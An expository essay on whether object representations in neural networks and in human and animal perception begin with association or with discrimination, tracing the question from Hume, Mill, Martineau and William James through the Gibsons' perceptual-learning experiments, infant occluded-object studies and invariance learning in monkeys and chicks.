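# Do object concepts in neural networks begin with association or with discrimination?

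## What are the two answers, and what counts as an object?

An artificial neural network trained to sort photographs usually contains units that respond to particular kinds of thing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one such unit in InceptionV1, a network that names what a photograph shows. The unit responds strongly to a dog's head, whichever way the head faces. It developed during training, without the engineers designing it. There are two old ideas about how such a response could develop.

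The first answer is association, which means learning to join items because they occur together or in succession. Photographs of dogs often show eyes, snouts, fur and tongues in much the same arrangement. On this view, the network came to respond to dogs because training joined those recurring features. The second answer is discrimination, which means learning to separate things. On this view, the network at first responded to dogs, cats, sofas and lawns without distinguishing them, and training taught it to tell them apart. It would have come to represent a snout separately only because a snout helped distinguish, say, a dog from a cat. Both ideas are older than computers. The philosopher James Mill explained our idea of a tree or a horse by association, while James Martineau, a critic of Mill's school, insisted on discrimination.

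A trained network's dog unit could have developed through association, discrimination or a mixture of the two. The American psychologist William James argued in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that experience trains the human mind by both joining and separating. He compared the two operations to a walker's legs, where each step of one prepares a step of the other. If networks also learn this way, the dispute is over which operation comes first and how much each contributes. Researchers can't make much progress on this while "object", "discrimination" and "first" each have several meanings.

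### How a network turns a photograph into a response

A neural network is a large mathematical function that chains together many small ones. The small functions are its neurons, or units, and they sit in layers, each layer feeding the next. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the standard description. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed function that works roughly as a threshold:

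a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the bias, σ is the threshold-like function, and a is the neuron's resulting activation for that input. The incoming numbers are the colour values of the pixels in the first layer and the activations of the previous layer in later ones. A neuron with large positive weights from a snout unit and a floppy-ear unit, and a negative weight from a wheel unit, will have a high activation for many photographs of dogs and a low one for most photographs of cars.

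A layer with a thousand neurons turns each photograph into a list of a thousand activations. An embedding is a list of numbers like this that represents an input to the network. We can treat each photograph's list as a point in a thousand-dimensional space and measure how close two photographs are. Two photographs of terriers might be close together, and a photograph of a lorry far from both.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. A direction is a weighted sum of the neurons in a layer, such as 0.8 times neuron 12 plus 0.6 times neuron 40, and the sum rises when the property is present. The simplest direction is a single neuron, like the dog-head unit. Researchers look beyond single neurons because one neuron may respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs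 and the fronts of cars.

The word "feature" has no settled meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current uses: a neuron, a direction, a part of a circuit, and an item in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned items, which can be quite narrow. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives "white and brown dogs" as a sample description of one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a condition that looser uses omit. They require a dog feature to occur with dogs in the input, and raising or suppressing it must also change what the network does about dogs.

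Training sets the weights, which start at roughly arbitrary values. In supervised training, the data come in pairs, such as a picture of an animal and the animal's name. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the right name. A learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, then changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over many examples. The training objective is the quantity this process reduces. This kind of objective scores only the output. A loss on animal names contains no term for snouts or fur, so if a snout feature develops, the most likely reason is that it helped the network predict the names.

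Self-supervised learning uses no human labels and creates its training task from the data. *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) gives the example of a language model that learns by predicting the next word of a sentence, where the text already contains the answer. With images, one can hide part of a picture and train the network to fill it in. Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026) describe another common method in *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*. A program takes two random crops of one photograph, sometimes flipping them or shifting their colours, and the loss falls as the embeddings of the two crops become more alike.

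A network trained on that task alone can solve it by giving every image the same embedding, a useless solution called collapse. A contrastive loss rules this out by pushing the embeddings of different photographs apart while it pulls the paired crops together. Other methods avoid collapse differently, for instance by making the numbers within an embedding vary independently of one another. The two crops may show different things. In a picture of a meal, Aubret and colleagues note, one crop may land on the food and the other on a fork.

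### Three things that "object" can mean

A "dog feature" usually means a feature for an object category, a kind of thing. Barez and colleagues' definition of a concept fits this sense. They define it as a reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts, and "a dog" is one of their examples. An object instance is one particular thing in a scene, distinct from others of its kind, such as this dog by this door. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a mug and "my coffee mug on the desk".

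They also describe how a person groups a rounded shape, a smooth surface and a muted colour into one mug, which is the object as a bound whole. Binding means representing which parts or properties belong to the same object instance. Instances and bound wholes are easy to confuse because a well-represented instance normally involves both. But "how many dogs are there?" is a question about instances, while "which tail goes with which head?" is about binding.

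Suppose a photograph shows two dogs on a lawn, a brown one with a red collar and a white one with a blue collar. The white dog stands partly in front of the brown one, so the brown dog's head shows on one side and its tail on the other.

Given a picture of two dogs, one in a red collar and one in a blue collar, a network might represent only the category "dog". Its dog feature would be highly active, but it might be just as active for one dog or for five. Another network might represent that there are two dogs, a red collar and a blue collar, but not which dog wears which. That network represents the instances but fails to bind the collars to them.

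A network can also represent an object as a whole without representing its category. A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into square patches and lets the patches exchange information. It has an embedding for every patch, so we can test whether the embeddings of any two patches show that they belong to the same object. They might correctly link the brown head and the brown tail as parts of one dog, with a white dog in between, even if the network had no feature common to dogs in general. Such a network could do equally well with a photograph of two machines of an unknown type.

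The choice of two dogs matters. If the photograph showed a dog and a chair, grouping patches by category could be mistaken for binding, a possibility that Li and colleagues raise. Dog-like patches would be grouped together, as would chair-like patches, and the result would look like a division into objects. With two dogs, the same procedure would group both animals as one object.

In the dispute between association and discrimination, evidence about one kind of object does not automatically apply to another. Mill's account, in which sensations merge into the idea of one thing, is largely about bound wholes, while a unit that responds to every dog represents a category. Associating things that occur together is also not enough to bind them into one object, since food and forks occur together and people still see them as separate.

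### Two ways to discriminate, four ways to come first

John Locke, whom James quotes at length, described discerning as a faculty of "distinguishing one thing from another". James used "discrimination" more broadly, to include noticing any part of an object. So discriminating can mean telling the brown dog from the white dog, or singling out the brown dog's brownness from its shagginess and size.

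A network could do either without the other. It could tell the two dogs apart by giving them embeddings that differ in all their thousand numbers, with no direction that tracks coat colour alone. It might also have a clean feature for coat colour and another for ear shape, yet give the same embedding to two brown dogs with floppy ears.

"First" is harder to define. Its plainest meaning is "earlier in training". For example, a network might learn to separate animals from vehicles within its first few thousand updates and dogs from wolves much later.

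Something can also come first in the sense that the training signal requires it. A contrastive loss can become low only if different photographs have different embeddings, whatever features the network develops along the way. This requirement holds throughout training, so it doesn't establish the order in which the network learns things.

"Begin" can also refer to order within the computation. In InceptionV1, units for eyes, snout and fur feed into the response to a dog's head. *VITAL* (2025), which presents a technique for visualising what units respond to, describes similar detectors for dogs' legs, ears and particular fur colours. These units come first each time the network processes a photograph, in the sense that the dog response depends on their output.

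The last meaning is logical. Nobody can join brown with shaggy without having them as two separate items. James used this point against the associationists, who built objects out of simple sensations. He argued that simple sensations are "products of discrimination carried to a high pitch", and so he treated discrimination before association in his book. The argument works for discrimination as the analysis of a whole into qualities, but less clearly for telling things apart, since a learner must presumably already have each dog as one thing to tell this dog from that one.

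A learning process may even presuppose something outside the learner. Lao (2026) argues in *Position* that unlabelled images still carry human supervision. When a dog stands in the middle of a picture, a photographer chose to frame it and a dataset maker chose to include the picture. An objective that pairs two crops of that picture relies on somebody having singled out the dog before training began.

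These four orders may disagree within a single network. For example, snout and fur units may sit below the dog unit in the computation but develop after it, if a crude response to dogs appeared early in training and more exact part detectors formed below it later. James called a closely related mistake about people the psychologist's fallacy. It is the assumption that an early, undivided state of mind must have contained all the parts that later analysis finds in the same object. A researcher who finds snout and fur units in a trained network and concludes that the network must have started from them risks the same mistake.

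## How did associationists and their critics explain the unity of a thing?

A peach has a colour, a taste, a shape and a certain firmness, yet we think of it as one thing. An old explanation was that these qualities all belong to a substance that underlies them. The Scottish philosopher David Hume doubted that anyone had an idea of such a substance. In *Of modes and substances*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he asked where the idea could have come from. Our eyes, ears and palate give us colours, sounds and tastes, and nobody thinks that substance is any of these. When we look inward we find passions and emotions, which aren't substance either. Hume concluded that our idea of a substance is only a collection of simple ideas that the imagination unites and to which we give a name.

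An idea is simple, in this sense, if it has no parts we could tell apart. According to UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, Hume's own example of something complex was an apple, because we can easily distinguish the colour, taste and smell that it unites.

The collection of qualities can also grow. Our idea of gold may begin as the idea of something yellow, heavy, malleable and fusible. When we learn that gold dissolves in aqua regia, a mixture of acids, we add this quality as if it had been part of the idea all along. Hume thought we do this because the connection among the qualities is the chief part of the idea, so any new quality connected to them in the same way becomes part of it.

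In *Of the antient philosophy*, Hume explained why a collection of qualities seems to be one thing. Thinking of something that really is simple takes a single effort of thought. When we think of a peach, its qualities are so closely related that our thought passes from one to the next without our feeling any transition. The two experiences are so alike that we mistake the peach for something simple. When we later look at it in another way and notice that its colour is distinct from its taste, we run into a contradiction. To escape it, we invent "an unknown something", a substance that holds the qualities together.

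James Mill relied more on repetition. He argued that we receive certain sensations together so often that their ideas "coalesce", and we then speak of them as one. Our idea of a tree, for example, merges the ideas of colour, extension, roughness, hardness, taste and smell, and the word "tree" names only that combination of sensations. Mill compared the merging to a wheel painted in the seven colours of the rainbow, which looks white when it spins. He thought these merged ideas could also combine with each other. The ideas of brick and mortar go into the idea of a wall, those of planks and nails into the idea of a floor, and all of these into the idea of a house.

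Alexander Bain, a later associationist, described the process for a pebble on the beach. We see its form and colour. If we pick it up, we feel its form as well, along with the sensation of touch, and if we knock it against another pebble, we hear a sound. For Bain, our idea of the pebble is the firm association of all these effects. A rose also has a smell and a taste, so it takes time to learn. Once we know it, the smell alone, or the feel of the thorny stalk, brings back the whole flower. James took both Mill's tree and Bain's pebble from a review by Martineau, who had quoted them to attack them.

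Association explains how the smell of a rose, in Bain's example, brings back its look much better than it explains why a person who sees, touches and smells the rose all at once takes it for one thing. The first is recall and the second is unity. David Hartley, who founded the associationist school in the eighteenth century, had a law for recall, which the American psychologist Mary Whiton Calkins quoted in *Association* (1896): when sensations A, B and C have occurred together often enough, A alone will excite the ideas of B and C.

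Calkins denied that association covers unity. She defined association so that its second item must be remembered or imagined, which excludes combining several present qualities into an object. The German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt called that combining "fusion" and listed it as a kind of association, which she thought was a mistake. The dispute is partly about the word "association", but it is also about substance, because a law about what A brings to mind doesn't explain why A, B and C seem to be one thing when all three are present.

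Hartley may never have noticed the gap, since he didn't start from separate qualities. He treated the whole effect of an orange as a single sensation, which leaves a single idea behind. His followers divided that effect into many sensations, so they needed association to combine them into the idea of an orange. An associationist can therefore begin with whole objects and use association only to connect the orange with other things, such as its tree or its name.

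### Martineau's red ball

Martineau thought Hartley had been right about the orange. He compared Hartley's followers to chemists who know the laws of combination but can't agree on a list of elements, since Mill counted at least half a dozen impressions where Hartley had counted one. Worse, he thought, they had the order backwards. In his view, we perceive objects whole before we distinguish their qualities. Even adults, who have practised analysis all their lives, stop noticing a steady hum, an even light or the constant weight of their clothes. The hum still affects how they feel, but they no longer hear it as something separate.

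His main example, which James quotes twice, is a red ivory ball. After seeing the ball for the first time, a person remembers everything they perceived of it at once, without distinguishing one quality from another. They can't yet think of its redness or its roundness.

The viewer then sees a white ball. It resembles the red one in almost everything except colour, so the viewer notices the colour and can now think of the first ball as a red object. Then an egg replaces the white ball. The colour hardly changes but the shape does, so the viewer notices the shape and can think of the first ball as a red, round object.

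Martineau's example works because the replacements come in an order that changes roughly one quality at a time. If the egg had come straight after the red ball, colour and shape would have changed together, and the viewer would have noticed a difference without being able to divide it into two. If qualities changed together more often, the viewer would learn to tell them apart more slowly.

Hume had imagined nearly the same experiment over a century earlier, in *Of abstract ideas*. When we see only a globe of white marble, we can't separate its colour from its form. Then we see a globe of black marble and a cube of white marble, which resemble the white globe in different ways. With practice we learn to attend to the white globe's shape by keeping the black globe in mind, and to its colour by keeping the white cube in mind. Hume relied on resemblance and Martineau on contrast, but both began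 with a whole that the viewer cannot yet divide.

This makes Hume harder to classify than his remarks on substance suggest. He counted the peach's colour and figure among its separable qualities, but he called the colour and form of the marble "perfectly inseparable". The bundle account is most plausible for qualities such as taste and colour, which we perceive through different senses. We see colour and visible shape together, and for these Hume started from the whole.

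Martineau also used the ball to explain why we think of an object as having its qualities. We say that the ball is red and round, not that it is redness plus roundness plus hardness. On his account, we think of the ball before any of its qualities. When we then distinguish its redness, we keep the noun for the ball and use an adjective for the redness. After we have removed the colour, shape and hardness in thought, something still seems to remain, because we never put the ball together from them. Martineau called this remainder the substance.

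In Martineau's account, the thing plays the same role as Hume's "unknown something", but we begin with it and discover its qualities afterwards. Hume thought we begin with the qualities and then invent the something to explain why they hold together. We can't decide between the two accounts from the way we speak, since both can explain it.

### What James kept from both sides

James accepted much of Martineau's description but not his conclusion that experience trains the mind by separation alone. In James's view, experience gives us "concreted objects" from the start, which blur into their surroundings and can be divided further. We both divide these objects and join them to other wholes as we move about or as one thing replaces another. He found it hard to say which operation contributes more.

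James's rule for impressions we have never had separately is that "all things fuse that can fuse, and nothing separates except what must." So while Mill had to explain how multiple sensations become one thing, James took the one thing for granted and had to explain how anybody comes to find parts in it.

James argued that we find a part in a whole only if we have met that part elsewhere. If all cold things were wet and all wet things cold, we would probably never distinguish coldness from wetness. He thought this was true of some real sensations. When we look at something near, our eyes turn inwards and change focus, and in ordinary life these adjustments always go together. Nobody can feel either one alone without special practice, for instance with prismatic glasses. Similarly, someone who has never tasted asafoetida, a pungent resin, by itself won't notice it in Worcestershire sauce.

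Few qualities ever occur alone, however, and the qualities that accompany them usually vary. If we meet a quality *a* with *b*, *c* and *d* on one occasion and with *e*, *f* and *g* on another, we gradually come to distinguish it from all of them. James called this the law of dissociation by varying concomitants, and the red ball was one of his illustrations.

William James admitted that he didn't fully know why meeting a quality in different combinations helps us notice it on its own. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer seemed to think that the repeated quality grows stronger than its companions because we meet it more often. James answered with the example of a boy who has seen only sloops and schooners, whose sails hang lengthwise, and then sees a square-rigged ship. If Spencer were right, the boy should now notice the lengthwise hanging he has seen so many times. James thought it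 far more likely that the boy would go home and talk about the crosswise sails, because they were new, and that he might never put the familiar quality into words.

Mill and James both explained a thing's unity by which qualities had occurred together in experience. If two qualities have always occurred together, Mill would say that they have coalesced, and James would say that nothing has ever separated them. Both accounts fit an adult who experiences the qualities as one thing, but they differ about early experience. According to Mill and Bain, a new pebble gives us several impressions, which become more unified with repetition. Martineau and James held that we experience the new pebble as one thing and find more qualities in it through comparison. The psychologists James Gibson, Eleanor Gibson and Leo Postman took up this disagreement again in the 1950s.

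We can't settle this by remembering our own early experience. Someone who has learned to pick out the notes in a chord can hardly believe that it ever sounded undivided, and so easily falls into the psychologist's fallacy. For James, the early and later hearings are two different thoughts about the same sound. The early thought never split into parts but was replaced by a new thought that has them.

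The German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz argued for the other side. Most listeners can't pick out the partial tones in a violin note, but if the physical cause of one of them changes, their judgement of the whole note changes too. Helmholtz took this as proof that listeners had been feeling the partial tone, mixed in with the rest. But the change shows only that the partial tone affects what they hear, not that they have a separate sensation of it.

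James's warning also can't show that early experience was undivided. James was less consistent about this than his famous phrase suggests. In one place he wrote without qualification that a baby feels everything as "one great blooming, buzzing confusion", and in another that this is probably so. His detailed cases are about adults who taste wine, listen for overtones or feel two points on the skin.

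James kept the law of contiguity, by which thinking of one object makes us likely to think of others we have experienced together with it. But he rejected the "huge error" of building thoughts from simple ideas that never change and keep coming back. Calkins similarly argued that the associationists treat ideas as independent things, each with a mysterious power to summon others, and she quoted a description of them as smooth atoms with hooks. She allowed psychologists to study ideas as if they were independent, as long as nobody mistook this working assumption for an observation.

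James used "association" for both an effect and its cause. The effect is a link between things we think of, and it is caused by a connection between processes in the brain. In his example, a person who touches an orange in a dark room thinks at once of its golden yellow colour, taste and smell. He even wrote that trees, men and houses are "nothing but clusters of qualities" that have merged through simultaneous stimulation.

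Mill could have written that sentence, and it fits badly with the preceding chapter, where objects come first and qualities later. We can reconcile the two by separating recall from unity: clusters of associated qualities explain why the touch of an orange brings back its colour, while fusion explains why the first orange was one thing. But James used "coalesced" here to explain recall, and Mill used that word to explain unity.

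He also thought that association could help discrimination. A beginner can hardly tell claret from burgundy, but drinks claret at one dinner, where people call it claret, and burgundy at another, where people call it burgundy. After a while, each taste brings back its own name and setting. The names differ far more than the flavours do, and James thought that they made the flavours easier to tell apart. More generally, B and C may be too alike to distinguish, but if B becomes associated with A, and C with D, the pair AB may be easy to tell from the pair CD.

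James knew that this couldn't be the whole explanation. Volkmann and Fechner, two German experimenters, had practised telling two compass points from one on their own skin. At first, the tip of the little finger could feel both points only when they were at least a Paris line apart, a little over two millimetres. After practice with the other fingers, half that distance was enough. The little finger hadn't been practised, so it had no new associates to help distinguish the two points. James suggested that a clear memory of feeling two points helps a person recognise a fainter case of the same thing.

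### Does discrimination have to come first?

When James put discrimination before association in his book, he was making a modest claim about the order of chapters. A stronger argument about the order of learning lies close to it:

1. Association joins items.
2. Items must be distinct before anything can join them.
3. Items become distinct through discrimination.
4. So discrimination comes before association.

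The problem is the word "distinct". Two compass points pressed on different places on the skin are physically distinct, but the person may feel only one. Mill left no room for this difference, because he held that having different ideas is the same as distinguishing them. His opponents, whom James called spiritualists, believed in a soul that compares ideas. They replied that two ideas can be distinct without anybody having an idea of their distinctness. We can agree with them on this without accepting their view of the soul.

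James's own evidence supports the same point. Two compass points that touch a person's back at the same time can feel like one, even when they are two or three inches apart. The person can tell much more easily that there are two if they touch one after the other. In another example, which James took from Helmholtz, each eye receives a slightly different picture, but we see a single solid object. A stereoscope produces the same effect from two flat drawings. James concluded that impressions separate more easily when they come in through distinct nerves, but that distinct nerves don't guarantee it.

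If "distinct" means physically separate, the third premise is false, because the body keeps many inputs apart before any learning takes place, much as a network receives a photograph already cut into patches. If "distinct" means that the learner has told the items apart, the third premise is true almost by definition, but the second becomes doubtful. Hartley's law requires only that A and B arrive in a way that lets a connection form between them, and this can happen without the learner noticing that they are two.

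James's theory also allows for this, although he didn't use it against the priority argument. He located the cause of association in the brain, and two brain processes can be separate even if the person has never distinguished what they respond to, so a connection might form between them before any discrimination in his sense.

The argument holds for association between things we think of, such as brownness and shagginess, because we must discriminate them before we can associate them in this way. Experience may form other kinds of connections without prior discrimination.

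The example of the two balls doesn't show that association comes first either. A person needs some trace of the red ball to notice that the white one differs from it, but that trace is enough, and the two balls need not have become associated beforehand. James described the second experience as a single thought of the white ball as different from the red one. One might call this joining, since it brings two things together, but it isn't association by Calkins' definition, because the white ball is in front of the viewer and nothing has to call it to mind.

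### What holds a bundle together, and what cuts out a whole?

Associationists must explain why some things that occur together become one object while others, such as food and forks, remain two. They can answer that some things occur together more consistently than others. A peach's colour always moves with its shape, but the peach is soon taken out of the bowl. With enough experience, the tightest clusters would be objects and the looser ones would be scenes.

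That answer is weaker for particular things seen at a glance. Take the brown dog in the red collar and the white dog in the blue one again. All four colours are present together, and past experience may never have paired either coat with either collar. Repetition then gives no reason to assign the red collar to the brown dog, but location does, because the collar is around that dog's neck. Hume could appeal to location, since he counted contiguity among the relations that unite a thing's qualities. But the unity would then depend mainly on where things are now rather than on how often they have occurred together. And if one dog stands partly in front of the other, grouping by nearness may join the wrong parts.

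Martineau, who holds that experience starts with wholes, must instead explain why the first whole is a ball rather than the ball together with the table and the room. His account begins with the ball already separated from its surroundings. His answer was that objects separate from a still background when they appear or change. Taking the ball away might therefore be what makes it an object for the viewer.

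But when a hand takes the ball away, the viewer doesn't treat the hand and the ball as one object. A good and natural reply is that the parts of the ball always move together, while the hand comes back without the ball. An associationist could have given this reply, because it groups parts that go together. So Martineau's wholes seem to need some joining before the viewer can distinguish any qualities in them.

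The difficulty is greater for James, because if everything fuses that can, a dog should fuse with the lawn it stands on. He described the beginning of experience both as a set of objects that blur into their surroundings and as one great confusion. If it is a set of objects, something has already divided the scene. If it is one confusion, the dog is itself a product of discrimination and comes before only its own qualities. The second description fits his rule better. It also means that neither James nor Mill starts with the object, since Mill assembles it from smaller things and James separates it from a larger one.

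The last column of the table gives the mistake that each account most readily invites.

| Account | Starting point | Source of unity | Status of qualities | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | Simple ideas, though colour and visible shape start undivided | Thought passes so easily between related qualities that they seem to be one thing | All that our idea of the thing contains; the substance behind them is an invention | Treating qualities as ready-made when we may have found them by comparison |
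| James Mill and Bain | Many sensations, often from several senses | Repetition, until the sensations coalesce | Ingredients of the thing | Assuming that the parts which later analysis finds were there in the first experience |
| Martineau | An undivided scene, from which change detaches whole objects | The object is whole before anyone analyses it | Attributes that contrast brings out one at a time | Taking for granted that the first whole is a single object |
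| James | Fused impressions | Fusion, wherever nothing forces a separation | Products of discrimination, which association can then join to other things | Leaving it unclear where one fused whole ends and the next begins |

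## What do people and animals learn first?

James and Eleanor Gibson tested the old dispute with an experiment in *Perceptual learning* (1955). On the traditional account, which they called enrichment, the senses provide too little information and memory supplies the rest. A patch of orange colour comes to look like an orange because we associate it with earlier tastes and touches. The Gibsons thought that the senses provide plenty of information from the start, and that we perceive better by "differentiating previously vague impressions" (quoted in Walent, 1963, *The effect of exposure conditions on the perceptual learning of a discrimination*).

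The Gibsons used a scribble, a coil with four loops. Seventeen similar scribbles had three, four or five loops, came in three widths, and faced left or right. The Gibsons mixed these with some quite different drawings and four exact copies of the original. A participant looked at the original for about five seconds, then went through the pack and picked out every card that seemed to be the same. Nobody told the participant which choices were correct. The participant repeated both steps until only the four copies seemed the same.

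On the first pass, twelve adults mistook an average of 3 of the 17 similar scribbles for the original. Ten children of about nine to eleven mistook nearly 8, and ten children of six to eight mistook more than 13. The adults needed about three passes to get everything right, the older children needed nearly five, and the youngest needed the most. Participants most often confused the original with scribbles that differed from it in only one respect. Since nobody corrected the participants, the Gibsons concluded that repeated looking was enough for them to notice loops and widths they had at first overlooked.

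The differences between the age groups are weaker evidence than the improvement within a session. In *On the Acquisition of Pattern Encoding Skills*, Diamond and Carey (1990) pointed out that older children might have done better because they knew their letters, since letters and digits also differ in number of turns, width and direction. Their own experiment used random patterns of nine dots. Participants saw three patterns and had to match distorted versions to them. Six-year-olds placed 62% of the most distorted versions correctly and adults 77%, where guessing would give 33%. So some of the improvement with age doesn't depend on reading. But six-year-olds have been seeing objects for six years, and neither experiment can show how that began. The experiments are evidence only about what comes first in learning the qualities of a pattern that people already see as one thing.

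### Postman's reply

Leo Postman answered the Gibsons the same year in *Association Theory and Perceptual Learning*. He thought "differentiation" named the result of learning without explaining it. The experimenter observes only that a child who once said "same" to fourteen scribbles now says it to one. An associationist can describe this as a change in the connections between stimuli and responses, with "same" becoming more firmly connected to the original scribble and losing its connection to the others. An associationist also did not have to believe that learning adds remembered images to bare sensations, as the word "enrichment" suggested.

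In *What Is Learned in Perceptual Learning?* (1955), the Gibsons replied that Postman had changed the subject by offering a theory of how responses become connected to stimuli. Their own theory was about what a person becomes able to respond to. To connect "same" to four loops but not to five, a person must be able to respond to the number of loops.

This is close to the argument that items must be distinct before they can be joined, and it has the same weakness. The child's visual system might register the number of loops, and connections to that number might form, before the child notices any loops. The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb had already proposed a mechanism for this in 1949. If one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them strengthens. Eventually a group of neurons works as a unit, which Hebb called a cell assembly. Walent counts this as an enrichment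 theory. The neurons must be physically separate, but no prior act of discrimination is needed.

Postman was right that the Gibsons hadn't offered a mechanism, and his complaint persisted after their exchange. Goldstone (1998) reviewed the field in *Perceptual Learning* and was persuaded by the psychologist Geoffrey Hall's argument that stronger and weaker associations explain many of the field's results more simply.

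Eleanor Gibson also studied rats, whose early experience she could control. She and Richard Walk raised some rats with metal shapes in their cages, and these rats later learned to tell such shapes apart faster than others. According to a later experiment that Walent describes, this advantage did not depend on food. With one black shape in the cage, the rats learned faster even if that shape was the wrong choice in the test. But in other experiments, Gibson, Walk and Thomas Tighe painted the shapes on a background and found no advantage. They suspected that the earlier shapes had helped because they stood apart from their surroundings in space.

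If that is right, the rats learned about the shapes only after something else had made the shapes stand out. The scribbles were also already separated, each on its own card. The Gibsons had shown how perceivers might discover an object's qualities, but had left open what makes it one object. Eleanor Gibson later criticised her own early work on related grounds. Adolph and Kretch, in *Gibson's Theory of Perceptual Learning*, quote her remark that "the old mistake was to start with static displays". When a thing moves, its surfaces keep their relations to one another while their relation to the background changes. She came to think this pattern is enough to specify a single, lasting object, so the perceiver doesn't have to assemble it.

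### Do infants see a hidden rod as one thing?

Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke tested how motion affects infants' perception of partly hidden objects in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (1983). Four-month-olds look less at a display as it becomes familiar, and they usually look longer at something new. Kellman and Spelke showed them a rod with its middle behind a block until they lost interest. Then they removed the block and showed either a complete rod or two short pieces with a gap where the block had been. Infants who had seen the partly hidden rod as one object should look longer at the two pieces.

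This happened when the rod had moved from side to side behind the block. When it had stayed still, the infants looked about equally at the complete rod and the pieces, although the two visible ends had been the same colour and lined up exactly. The infants even seemed to treat a straight piece above the block and an irregular shape below it as one object if the two moved together. They could hardly have learned this from seeing that pair before. The qualities adults would use can't explain it either, because matching colour and aligned edges weren't enough when the rod stayed still.

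Spelke concluded that infants have an early conception of what an object is, which doesn't come from experience with particular things. In her account, this conception includes the principle that an object's parts stay connected and move together. This would explain how infants perceive a ball as a separate object, which Martineau's account took for granted.

Newborns responded in the opposite way. In *Newborn and Older Infants' Perception of Partly Occluded Objects* (1990), Alan Slater and colleagues showed babies a few days old a moving rod behind a block. The babies then looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two pieces before and the whole rod was new. Scott Johnson and José Náñez found no preference either way in two-month-olds (*Young Infants' Perception of Object Unity in Two-Dimensional Displays*, 1995). But when Johnson and Richard Aslin made the block narrower, so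 that more of the rod showed, two-month-olds responded as if the rod were whole (*Perception of Object Unity in 2-Month-Old Infants*, 1995).

Johnson's explanation is that infants start with the visible pieces and learn to join them over the first few months. Part of what they learn may be where to look. In *Where Infants Look Determines How They See* (2004), Johnson, Jonathan Slemmer and Dima Amso recorded the eye movements of three-month-olds. Those who later responded as if the rod were whole had looked at the rod more and followed its motion more. This is only a correlation, and infants who already see a whole rod may be more interested in following it.

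Spelke's side can reply that newborns fail because they see smooth motion poorly. In *Perceptual Completion in Newborn Human Infants* (2006), Eloisa Valenza and colleagues made the rod jump between positions instead of gliding, and newborns then looked longer at the broken rod. *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects by Young Chicks* (1995), by Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara, reports supporting evidence from animals. After newly hatched chicks became attached to a partly covered triangle, they preferred a complete triangle to one with the covered part missing. These results make it hard to believe that every infant needs months of repetition to see two visible ends as one thing. But they don't show that a newborn has a concept of an object, because a simpler visual rule for grouping things that move together would produce the same behaviour.

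Improvement after birth also isn't necessarily due to association. Gibson and Walk placed kittens raised in the dark on a glass surface that looked like solid ground on one side and a sheer drop on the other. *Eleanor Jack Gibson* (Spelke, 2023) recounts that the kittens crossed both sides on their first day in the light but avoided the drop days later. Every crossing had been safe, so they can't have learned to avoid the drop by associating it with a fall. Some kind of experience did matter, though, because later work reviewed by Adolph and Kretch found that cats avoid drops only after they have moved around by themselves. Infants may come to see the whole rod through a similar mixture of growth and practice.

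The rod experiments are about how infants bind parts into wholes and what comes first in development. Spelke and Johnson both assume that the infant can already tell the visible ends of the rod from the block, so some separation comes before the infant sees the two ends as one object. But this separation may be built into the visual system rather than being the kind of discrimination that James thought we learn from experience.

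### Can association change which object we see?

A dog at the edge of our vision and the same dog seen directly produce very different patterns on the retina. One way to learn that these patterns belong to the same object is to associate patterns that occur close together in time. When we notice something to one side, our eyes move to it, and a fraction of a second later it is in the centre of our view. Nuo Li and James DiCarlo interfered with this sequence in *Unsupervised Natural Experience Rapidly Alters Invariant Object Representation in Visual Cortex* (2008).

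They recorded from neurons in two monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain that responds to objects. Suppose a neuron responded more to a boat than to a cup. The boat appeared either above or below the point where the monkey was looking, and the monkey moved its eyes towards it. At one of these positions, but not the other, the computer replaced the boat with the cup while the eyes were moving. Over an hour or two, the neuron's preference for the boat weakened at the position where the swaps happened, and some neurons began to prefer the cup there. The preference stayed much the same at the other position.

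So experience had started to connect the boat at the edge of vision with the cup at the centre, even though no reward depended on treating the two as the same. This is good evidence that association in time affects which views of an object a neuron responds to similarly. But the monkeys were adults whose neurons already preferred one object to another, so the experiment can't show whether association originally produced those preferences.

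Chicks are better suited to that question because experimenters can control what a chick sees from hatching. For *The Development of Invariant Object Recognition Requires Visual Experience with Temporally Smooth Objects* (2018), Justin Wood and Samantha Wood raised chicks with a single virtual object. The object changed smoothly from one view to the next for some chicks and abruptly for others. The chicks that had seen smooth changes were better at recognising their object from unfamiliar angles and at telling it from a different object.

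The second result matters because joining the views of one object by association apparently helped the chicks distinguish that object from another. This happened at the start of their visual life, so the experiment bears on the order of learning more directly than the monkey experiment does. But the chicks had only one object in front of them and no clutter to separate it from, so they may have had to learn only that its many views belonged to one thing, without learning where the object ended.

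József Fiser and Richard Aslin studied a different kind of joining, learning which shapes go together in space. In *Unsupervised Statistical Learning of Higher-Order Spatial Structures from Visual Scenes* (2001), adults watched a series of grids, each containing several unfamiliar black shapes. Unknown to them, the shapes came in pairs with a fixed arrangement. For example, one shape might always have another directly to its right. Each grid contained several pairs, and nothing marked where one ended and the next began. After a few minutes of just looking, the adults picked the real pairs as more familiar than other arrangements of the same shapes.

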